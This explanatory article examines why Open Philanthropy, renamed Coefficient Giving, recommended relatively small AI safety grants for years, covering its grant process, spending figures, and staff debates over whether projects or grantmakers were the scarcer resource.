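# How Open Philanthropy has explained the pace and size of its AI safety grantmaking

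## What is Open Philanthropy, and how much has it given to AI safety?

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that researches causes and advises wealthy donors on which projects to fund. The causes it funds include global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, housing policy, biosecurity and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested in it, and became the largest funder in the field.

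AI safety has two main branches. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy has also funded capacity building, meaning courses, fellowships, career advice and other ways of bringing people into the field. Until 2023, staff grouped all this work with biosecurity under the label "longtermist". Since then, they have called the group the global catastrophic risks (GCR) portfolio.

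People who want more done about AI risk have often asked why such a rich funder did not give more, and sooner. Open Philanthropy staff have answered, at different times, that there were few good projects, that the organization lacked people to find and assess them, and that it would not lower its standard for a grant.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), Tuna recalled that most people had told the couple to follow their passions, and that this advice did not get them very far. Instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures, which still has none of its own, they worked with GiveWell to build a separate research project whose findings other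 donors could also use.

That project was GiveWell Labs, which Karnofsky started with Alexander Berger. It gradually grew into Open Philanthropy, where Berger is now chief executive. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives the organisation's age as seven, ten or thirteen years, depending on which founding date is used. The latest of these dates is June 2017, when Open Philanthropy became independent, according to GiveWell (2017). The two organisations now have separate staff, finances and governing bodies. When Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds that other large donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

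Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does "not ultimately control" what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their fortune, Berger wrote in 2024. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. Later they made many decisions themselves, and by 2024 the couple were again taking a larger part. When staff reviewed the split between global health and catastrophic risks at the end of 2022, they made a recommendation to the couple. Good Ventures can also stop funding a subject. In 2024, according to *An update from Good Ventures*, it gave up a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise. When staff explain the level of giving, they are therefore explaining their advice, which the funders were free to exceed or ignore.

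### The path of a grant

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that does mathematics and computer science research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to MIRI of $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a current guide for grantees, describes five stages, and the MIRI grants fit them well enough to serve as an example.

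A grantmaker is the staff member who finds, investigates and recommends grants (a senior one often has the title of program officer). The first step is to find something to fund. Staff sometimes publish a request for proposals, a public call for applications on stated subjects, but they find most grantees through their own search. This step was easy with MIRI because it already had researchers and a research agenda. Staff call a project a shovel-ready opportunity when it already has people and a plan and needs little of their time. Where no project exists, they can try active grantmaking, in which they identify what is missing, recruit a founder and help to start the project. This takes far more staff time per dollar at the beginning. It also requires strategic clarity, which means knowing which intermediate goals would make good outcomes from AI more likely. Without that knowledge, staff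 can't tell which projects are missing. A shortage of projects slows giving more at this stage than at any other.

If the first conversation goes well, the grantmaker writes a short note for senior colleagues and starts the investigation if they agree. The investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time, but complex or multi-year grants need four to six months. Both staff time and expertise limit grantmaking. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it limited the size of MIRI's first grant, in 2016, because staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. Under current rules, a renewal can skip the opening note if the amount has not grown much, so MIRI's second grant, which was seven and a half times the first,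 would have needed one.

The grantmaker then presents the full case to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within two weeks. Staff recommend a grant only if its expected benefit per dollar meets a minimum, called the cost-effectiveness bar. Nobody can observe that benefit directly for catastrophic risks, so staff rely on comparison, ranking and judgement.

In the early years, program officers made their case for grants to Karnofsky and Tuna. Open Philanthropy let a program officer devote up to 40 percent of a portfolio to grants that the two could imagine supporting if they knew more, even if the written case did not persuade them. A further 10 percent could go to "discretionary" grants, which received only basic checks.

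Budgets that leaders set in advance also limit grantmaking at this stage. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that staff had estimated how much yearly spending would use up the capital available for longtermist grants over 20 to 50 years, and had used that estimate as an anchor for the budget.

In the last step, the funder, either Good Ventures or another partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) lists the larger MIRI grant, dated October 2017, as recommended by Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy, funders paid over 98 percent of the roughly 200 grants that staff conditionally approved in 2016, and the few exceptions were grantees who cancelled or postponed. The median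 wait for payment in 2024 ranged from 22 days for an American nonprofit to 76 days for a foreign university. The formal decision is therefore unlikely to explain low spending. If the funders limited giving, they did so earlier, through the size of the budget and the choice of causes.

After paying a grant, the grantmaker checks in with most grantees, often every six months, and investigates again for a renewal. So every grant adds later work for the people who must also find new grants.

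### Who gave the explanations

Karnofsky wrote many of the early ones. He led Open Philanthropy from its independence in 2017, became co-chief executive with Berger in 2021, and stepped down from that role in 2023 to work on AI risk full-time. He left the organisation in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

Berger, sole chief executive since 2023, came from the global health side. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he had at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Tuna said in her 2026 interview that for years she was glad others worked on AI safety but did not fully share their urgency. Karnofsky's statements about the importance of AI are therefore not reliable evidence of what everyone with a say over the budget believed.

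Below them, staff divided the work by subject. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) introduced himself as the program officer in charge of the whole area. Luke Muehlhauser became responsible for AI governance and policy and, according to Coefficient Giving, handed the American part to Caleb Watney in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when very powerful AI might arrive, took charge of technical AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro succeeded her, and she left the organisation in 2025. Claire Zabel ran capacity building and now leads a team that plans for very powerful AI arriving within a few years. Each of them knew one part of the field best, so Muehlhauser's statement that good projects were scarce applies only to governance, and Cotra's remarks on staffing only to technical research.

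### What it gave

The figures for AI giving come from several hands, and the people who compiled them drew the boundary of the subject in different places.

The public database of grants is the best evidence for the early years. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), an outside analysis of 107 of those grants, found that annual giving rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. Its projections imply a trend line rising from about $3 million in 2015 to almost $60 million in 2021, in 2020 dollars. But the trend accounts for only 42 percent of the variation in the annual totals.

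Much of the rest comes from single large awards. Open Philanthropy often commits several years of support at once, and the database records the full amount in the year of the award. In 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, quotes a 2017 estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending that year, which cannot have included a full year of the OpenAI money. A 2021 award gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an academic research centre. When the recorded total falls after a year of large awards, it may mean only that grantees were still spending the money they had.

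Three different totals have been published for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024. A comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses grant data to put it at $63.6 million. Berger's letter reports $46 million for technical research alone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which is close to what others call capacity building. All three may be correct, since they differ in scope and some grants are never made public. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which also relies on the public lists, treats the unpublished amount as unknown. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy displayed a running total of more than 240 grants and $370 million for its AI focus area.

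| Period | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2021 | Rising by about $9 million a year | AI focus area, fitted trend in 2020 dollars | *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety, counted from the database | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| All years to May 2024 | Over $370 million | AI focus area, running total | Open Philanthropy |
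| 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety, counted from grant data | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, comment |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety only | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving, later in 2026 |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving, later in 2026 |
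| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving, later in 2026 |

Only rows with the same scope are comparable. The $351 million for 2025 is more than seven times the $46 million for 2023, but part of that increase comes from a wider definition.

Even under the wider definitions, the older sums look modest. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI safety's share at about $336 million, or 12 percent, of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away since 2017. It also puts Moskovitz's wealth at over $12 billion, so AI safety giving in 2023 was less than 0.4 percent of his wealth.

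In his 2023 planning, Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30 to 50 percent of all available funding. If one treats the $12 billion as the capital and ignores investment returns, a steady pace under that plan would be between $72 million a year (30 percent over 50 years) and $300 million a year (50 percent over 20 years). Those sums would have to cover biosecurity as well as AI. Spending $46 million on AI is unremarkable on the slowest schedule but very low on the fastest.

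Open Philanthropy's statements argued for a fast pace of grantmaking. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that in 2016 it saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that would bring a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky argued the same year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the work under way was "well short of what it productively could be" and that philanthropy could help. The complaint is that Open Philanthropy believed this and advised donors with more than $12 billion, yet for most of the following decade recommended sums for AI that were small relative to both the donors' wealth and the danger.

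## Why did it say there was too little worth funding?

Open Philanthropy staff described good AI projects as scarce from the year they made AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016) announced that priority in May 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and made the case for it in a companion post. He saw few shovel-ready opportunities in AI. By default he preferred causes with plenty of them, because Open Philanthropy was short of staff relative to money, but AI seemed important enough to justify an exception. The "bet" he announced was mainly of senior staff time, which he called the scarcer resource, and he warned that it "could be a long time" before staff recommended large sums for AI.

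Karnofsky believed that some of the few organisations already working on AI risk had substantial room for more funding. But their staff overlapped little with mainstream machine learning, and he wanted top researchers from that field to take a leading role. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. Most seemed broadly supportive, but most had spent little time on the risks. So although the field had able researchers, few had a safety project to propose.

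Karnofsky also feared doing harm. Publicity about AI risk could lead to exaggerated press coverage, premature regulation, and then hostility from researchers who opposed the regulation. If a funder promoted research that leading researchers did not support, people might take the whole subject less seriously. He therefore wanted wide consultation before any major grant and technical experts to judge technical work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had co-funded a request for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. An expert panel chose the grantees, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had chosen them. Relying on experts guarded against bad grants, but it made the pace of grantmaking depend on people he described as extremely busy.

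### The explanation from year to year

Karnofsky's yearly reviews give a less uniform account than the 2016 post. His *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* (2017) put AI grants for 2016 at about $11 million. Half of that went to the year's largest AI grant, $5.56 million to start CHAI, a new centre at Berkeley. Karnofsky would not predict whether AI giving would rise or fall in 2017, because staff did not know what opportunities they would find. But he wrote that staff could "fairly easily" raise total giving across all causes if they made that a goal. They chose to hold the total level while they worked out how to divide money between causes and when to save it instead.

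In a March 2018 review, Karnofsky put the AI total for 2017 at about $40 million. Excluding the OpenAI grant, it was only about $10 million and had not grown. He expected longtermist causes to receive large allocations eventually, but called them less shovel-ready than causes with nearer-term benefits and considered keeping money in reserve for them.

A year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (2019) that Open Philanthropy would hold more money back while it sought "more clarity and confidence" about which causes to favour, and that it would probably avoid major growth in total giving. This is a different explanation from a shortage of projects, because a funder that is unsure of its priorities might wait even if it had good proposals.

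Staff discussed the same choices in interviews with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), Beckstead, a program officer who had worked on major AI grants, discussed where such sums could do the most good. Karnofsky's February 2018 interview covered, among other topics, when it is better to hold on to money and why Open Philanthropy was building a research field around safe AI. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours why he had written a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Much of the reason, he said, was that "we're making really big decisions" based on that kind of belief.

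Open Philanthropy took years to check the belief. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (2020), Karnofsky reported that research into whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades had proved much harder than expected. Open Philanthropy needed the answer to decide how to divide its capital between longtermist and other work. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (2021), he reported a model of how fast to spend, but it covered only causes with nearer-term benefits, so it gave no guidance on AI.

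In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (2022), Karnofsky and Berger aimed to double total giving within a year and triple it by 2025. In May 2023, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that longtermist spending had been limited mostly by "the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". He added that the longtermist areas had matured and could now absorb more money, but by then Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value in a year.

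Berger's summary is simpler than Karnofsky's explanations at the time. Between 2017 and 2021, Karnofsky cited unsettled priorities at least as often as a lack of projects to fund, and he was usually writing about Open Philanthropy's total giving. His reviews are evidence that too few AI projects were ready to fund in 2016 and 2018, but they do not establish that this shortage alone kept AI spending down in 2017 or after 2018.

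### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

The most detailed account of the shortage, Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), covers AI governance. It begins with the difficulty of choosing goals. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Similarly, faster AI progress might make politics less hostile by increasing economic growth, but it would leave less time to prepare. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning that staff did not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

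He used arithmetic to explain why this matters. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of the failures instead did 100 units of harm each, the expected benefit would fall to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), at $100,000 each. The chance of success is the same, but the grant may now fall below the cost-effectiveness bar.

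In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) described this problem as part of a larger one. Giving his own views rather than Open Philanthropy's, he said that since about 2015 staff had struggled to find enough good governance grants to spend as quickly as they wanted. He named three bottlenecks, each of which rules out an obvious solution to the others.

The simplest approach would be to fund people who share the funder's concern for the long-term future and trust them to find useful work. Muehlhauser thought very few people shared that concern, and fewer still also had the skills for AI governance.

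A funder can hire people who do not share its concern, as long as it can tell them what to achieve. For example, a think tank can promote a safety standard without any view about the far future. Most of Open Philanthropy's governance grants had gone to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not longtermists. But this approach requires the funder to know which goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement even on whether faster AI progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years earlier.

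The remaining option is to pay for research that would identify the right goals. Few longtermists were available to do it, and Muehlhauser found it hard to delegate to anyone else. In a minority of cases, this was because the research could spread dangerous information. More often, he wrote, it was because the right approach to a question depends on whether the researcher is thinking about the long-term future, so an outsider would produce a different study even with the same title and budget.

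Muehlhauser estimated that "a few thousand" people would call themselves primarily longtermist. He started from a figure of about 6,500 active members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In a 2019 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 40 percent of respondents chose the long-term future as their top cause, and 40 percent of 6,500 is 2,600. He said the true number could be higher or lower, and checked his guess with David Moss of Rethink Priorities. For comparison, he noted that the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters.

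The estimate of 2,600 people counts only those in the effective altruism movement who rank the long-term future first, but the bottleneck it supports concerns anyone sympathetic to the idea. The estimate leaves out, for example, a security official who worries about AI catastrophe but has never heard of effective altruism. The scarcity was probably real, but its size depended partly on where Open Philanthropy looked and how closely it expected people to share its reasons.

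The lack of strategic clarity is harder to dismiss, because more money would not have settled those disagreements quickly. But a funder can support people who disagree. By late 2024, Muehlhauser was saying that his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies and instead funded many people to develop and debate them, including some who argued for nearly opposite measures. The 2021 bottlenecks had not ruled out this approach, but it requires enough capable people to hold the debate, so the shortage of people mattered more than the lack of agreed goals.

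### A dispute over conservative AI policy

In late 2024, people argued about whether the claim held for one small part of the field, American AI policy work aimed at conservatives. Muehlhauser had written that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre and that work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and neglected. He said his team regularly recommended such projects to several funders. A reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them.

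Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as fuzzy and open to change, and did not think they should affect what people chose to work on. His team had searched for years and found only a few projects above its funding bar. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, ready for this work. He wrote that the bottleneck was good opportunities, "not 'available funding.'"

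Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. Muehlhauser had said that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Habryka argued that founders had a strong reason to work on something else if the largest donor avoided a subject and the rest usually refused to fund it. He also thought that choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures kept Open Philanthropy from meeting most of the people who could do good work with conservatives. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful overall.

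In reply, Muehlhauser said that his team had consistently helped conservative-facing work find funding. He added that Good Ventures directly funded many people who dealt with Republicans, including fellows of Horizon, a programme that places technology experts in government. He rejected Habryka's estimate that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and said that it was wrong for his own team in particular. He said that any capable people Habryka knew should answer the request for proposals. As for the projects that Open Philanthropy had not helped, he guessed that staff had not thought they were very good.

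Much of what Muehlhauser and Habryka said can be true at once. Muehlhauser was describing the projects his team had seen, while Habryka was talking about people who never applied or never started, and who would not show up in applications. Muehlhauser's years of searching are evidence against the idea that strong groups were waiting unnoticed, but much weaker evidence against the idea that potential founders had looked at the likely funders and chosen other work. Neither side published a list of projects or rejections that would settle the matter.

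### Can the largest funder take the supply of projects as given?

Habryka's objection applies well beyond conservative policy. People thinking of leaving a job to start an AI safety group will consider who might fund it, and for most of this period the most likely funder was Open Philanthropy. If it gives little, fewer people start projects, and its staff then find few to fund. The shortage they report is real, but Open Philanthropy's past giving is one of its causes.

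The best reply is that Open Philanthropy did try to increase the supply of work worth funding. In 2016, Karnofsky listed "pipeline building" among the kinds of grants it planned to make. Besides CHAI, it paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which received Open Philanthropy's largest AI award of 2018. It also created the AI Fellowship, which it said was meant to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community around them.

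The clearest success is MATS, a programme that trains people for research careers in AI safety. Berger recalled in 2026 that Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to MATS, then a student side project at Stanford. It ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff. He also chose the example knowing how well it had turned out, so it does not show how often such grants succeed.

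MATS supports Open Philanthropy's explanation in one respect, since a programme that begins with five fellows needs several years before it can supply a field with researchers. But it also weakens the explanation, because the first grant was less than 1 percent of the award to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy could have afforded dozens of similar attempts, even if most had failed. To fund them, staff would have needed more student projects of this kind, or founders willing to start them, and Berger wrote that for many of the best grants they had to recruit a founder first.

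Open calls are another way to find projects, and Open Philanthropy was slow to rely on them. Karnofsky and Berger described several new ones in their review of 2021 and contrasted them with the searching and networking that produced most grants. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million in awards from one call in technical AI safety. That was more than Open Philanthropy had recommended for all AI work in 2016. The recipients included academics at Princeton, Stanford and Toronto, the kind of mainstream researchers Karnofsky had wanted to attract six years earlier.

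The field had grown by 2022, so the same call in 2017 would probably have drawn fewer good proposals. But Karnofsky noted in 2016 that many strong academics had applied to the Future of Life Institute's call the year before, so Open Philanthropy had early evidence that some of the missing projects would appear if a funder asked for them. Under Karnofsky's rule, it would still have needed technical experts to judge the applications.

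## Why did it have so few grantmakers?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person whose main job was to fund technical AI safety research. Dewey, who had run the AI programme in 2017, left before May 2021, and Ajeya Cotra began making grants in November 2022. Cotra explained the situation publicly in 2023, when many people in the field thought that money had become very tight. She wrote that AI safety was a top priority and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it, but all three of its teams that dealt with AI were understaffed and could not assess every plausible grant. The shortage was worst in technical research, where Cotra had no team and expected only one person to join her that October.

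When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised money to many people who worked on catastrophic risks. Cotra spent her first months working full-time on applications from those who had lost this funding, largely academics. After that, she spent much of her time on renewals and on proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers referred to her.

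Cotra held off on open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies. She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate or career change. In Open Philanthropy's experience, new organisations often brought complications, particularly if their founders were young. Senior staff had not had time to agree on a policy for such grants, so Cotra had to think each one through from scratch. The lack of staff therefore delayed some projects and kept Open Philanthropy from hearing about others.

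### What Cotra and Karnofsky said in interviews

Cotra gave a fuller account in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in October 2025, shortly before she left for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She had joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and made no grants for more than six years. Instead, she wrote long reports on questions such as when very powerful AI might arrive, largely because Karnofsky wanted to understand them in depth. She thought that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do this research. So Open Philanthropy had people who knew the subject, but at least one of them was writing reports rather than making grants.

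The FTX emergency pushed Cotra into grantmaking. She made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks and disliked how little she could learn about any of them. Everyone who had worked on technical grants before her had left, some for FTX's own foundation, so she took over a portfolio with no leader. From 2015 to 2022, by her account, most decisions had relied on rules of thumb, such as whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. Cotra wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent a catastrophe, and to defend it against informed critics. She knew this would mean fewer grants in the short term.

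As a compromise, Cotra handled renewals and referrals fairly quickly and worked in more depth on a narrow request for proposals on benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents. The request led to $25 million in grants, about half of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical research in 2024. She was happy with the result, but acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort.

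Hiring helped less than she had hoped. Her plan was still vague, so she needed recruits who would take to it immediately. She also found them hard to manage, and thought she might have finished the benchmark grants faster alone. Karnofsky, her former manager, had left, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI and had little time to argue with her about the approach. In September 2024 she took four months off. In 2023 she had described a team that needed more people, but her later account suggests that new people could not have done much until someone had the time and a clear enough plan to direct them.

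Open Philanthropy's neglect of information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models, was probably in part a staffing problem, although Karnofsky did not describe it as one when he looked back. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), published while he was on leave, a listener asked what Open Philanthropy should have done two to five years earlier. Karnofsky wished that people had started sooner on tests for dangerous abilities and on safety standards, and that Open Philanthropy had pushed information security much harder. Berger wrote in 2025 that no one on the staff had clearly been responsible for the subject in recent years, although Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early.

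### Giving grew faster than staff

In March 2024, Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had "hired too slowly" for its GCR work. Between 2019 and 2022, GCR grantmaking grew more than sevenfold, while the number of program staff only doubled. As a result, he wrote, Open Philanthropy had too few staff to take up all the opportunities that appeared once AI risk became a public concern.

Open Philanthropy multiplied its GCR giving by seven with only twice as many people. That ratio is a sign of strain, because every grant adds later work, but giving can also grow faster than staff for harmless reasons. Tripling a grant to a known organisation takes much less than three times the work, and a single large award can raise the total without adding much to anyone's workload. Anyone who blames low spending before 2022 on a lack of grantmakers has to explain why the same lack did not prevent the sevenfold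 growth. Berger's admission fits 2023 better, because he reported that GCR giving had not increased much that year and that the expansion had gone mainly into hiring.

He also thought that Open Philanthropy had given too few people the chance to lead. Until January 2024, its four most senior GCR program leaders had all been there for at least five years, and three of them for at least eight. Berger almost missed hiring Howie Lempel, who became interim head of the GCR work. He wouldn't have known that Lempel might be available if Muehlhauser hadn't told him. As a partial defence, Berger said that other funders had long neglected catastrophic risks, so there was no large profession to recruit from. He expected to make 10 to 15 hires from the hiring round that was then ending, but worried that too many would be junior.

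*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reported that a search for a senior outsider with extensive experience of technical AI safety had failed. Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024. Open Philanthropy as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 that year, so it could clearly recruit, but it could not find or persuade an experienced person in this speciality.

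A few months before his team's 2025 request for proposals, Favaloro replied to Ozzie Gooen, who had criticised how little Open Philanthropy did for technical research and guessed that it had one full-time grantmaker. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much over the previous year or two, and said the shortage was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects they found that were ready to start.

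The request for proposals was a better test. According to Coefficient Giving, it helped technical giving more than triple in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants, or less than $800,000 each on average. Staff also changed the approval process for these grants to move faster. The growth is strong evidence that a larger team and an open call could raise spending quickly. The same call might not have worked as well in 2022, because better AI models had made safety experiments more useful by 2025. Favaloro may have found so little in his search because he looked for projects that were already complete, whereas a call prompts researchers to design new ones.

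Pay also made hiring difficult. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that some candidates considered safety work at a large AI company about as valuable as grantmaking and could earn millions of dollars a year there. Coefficient Giving would not match those sums, but it was considering changes to make its pay more competitive. Higher pay elsewhere can explain why people turn down offers, but not a failure to look for candidates, which was a large part of Berger's complaint about earlier years.

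### Muehlhauser's case for more grantmakers

By May 2026, staff described a surplus of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, while also advising dozens of other funders. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

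Muehlhauser wanted more staff mainly because his team was doing more active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants or judging applications. He had dozens of missing projects in mind, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors, and the team had received no good applications for many of them.

The team had closed a request for proposals to make time for this work, although Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both. Julian Hazell, who had recently left the team, wrote in 2026 that he had regularly seen plausible proposals rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. This is more direct evidence of a staff shortage than any ratio of dollars to people, though he did not say how many such proposals there were.

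Scott Alexander, a writer who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted that the money had to go unspent. He named five organisations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. SFF's temporary grantmakers look into such groups for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this method works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

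In reply, Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group might lack money even when his staff admired its work:

- The group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the cost-effectiveness bar.
- It has new plans, but Coefficient Giving funded it recently and cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
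- It is waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do.

More grantmakers would shorten the wait for an investigation and allow more frequent reviews. They would do little for a group that wants a different funder, and nothing for a project whose expected benefit is too small. Some of the funding gaps Alexander pointed to were therefore consistent with Muehlhauser's argument but were not evidence for it. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all the five organisations, most of them within the past year.

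Muehlhauser said that nearly all of SFF's grants, as far as he knew, responded to applications, whereas most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and active grantmaking. This is a reasonable answer to Alexander's dilemma, because judging an established group is a different job from creating a new one. But it doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving could not hire temporary staff like SFF's to shorten its own queue.

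### The hiring bar

Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and that he had extended the deadline for the round then open because too few people had applied. An applicant later posted a rejection email for the GCR grantmaker and senior generalist roles that cited more than 1,500 applications. Many readers found this hard to reconcile with a shortage. Both could be true if few applicants were suitable. In that case, Coefficient Giving was short of people it was willing to hire, and more applications would help only if they came from stronger candidates.

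Hazell and Muehlhauser also partly disagreed about how senior grantmakers had to be. Hazell had earlier told Alexander that the people in short supply were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired early in their careers and who had directed large sums within 18 months. But junior staff need managers, and he could hire only so many before he needed more managers. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers did not have to be senior, but that he had met many bright applicants who lacked other qualities the job required.

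One reader asked why Coefficient Giving did not make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it would not hire anyone below its bar for fit. He said one of several reasons was that managers' time was scarce and had other valuable uses.

By his own figures, that rule gives up a lot of good. Suppose a weaker recruit moves $30 million, and each dollar does two-thirds as much good as usual. The grants would still do as much good as $20 million of ordinary ones. The recruit would cancel that gain only by distracting managers from a similar amount of good work, or by making some grants that do serious harm. Either could happen, and the true gain is smaller than $20 million because unspent money can still do good a year later. But Muehlhauser had argued that AI was changing the world too fast for such delays, so he needed a stronger defence of the bar than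 the one he gave. Readers suggested that he hire more managers first, which Berger had also planned to do in 2024.

### Can projects and grantmakers both be scarce?

Another reader questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He assumed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and that there were about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would cover only about three organisations. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was more useful to count everyone who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. The reader was not convinced, because he thought almost anyone could be counted in that group.

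The disagreement comes from a tension between two explanations, that good projects were scarce and that grantmakers were scarce. If grantmakers only judge applications and few good ones arrive, a small staff can handle them and a new recruit has little to do. If good applications pile up unread, projects are not scarce. Both shortages can exist together only if grantmakers can use their time to bring about projects that would not otherwise exist. Active grantmaking is meant to do this, so the case for hiring in 2026 depends on whether it works.

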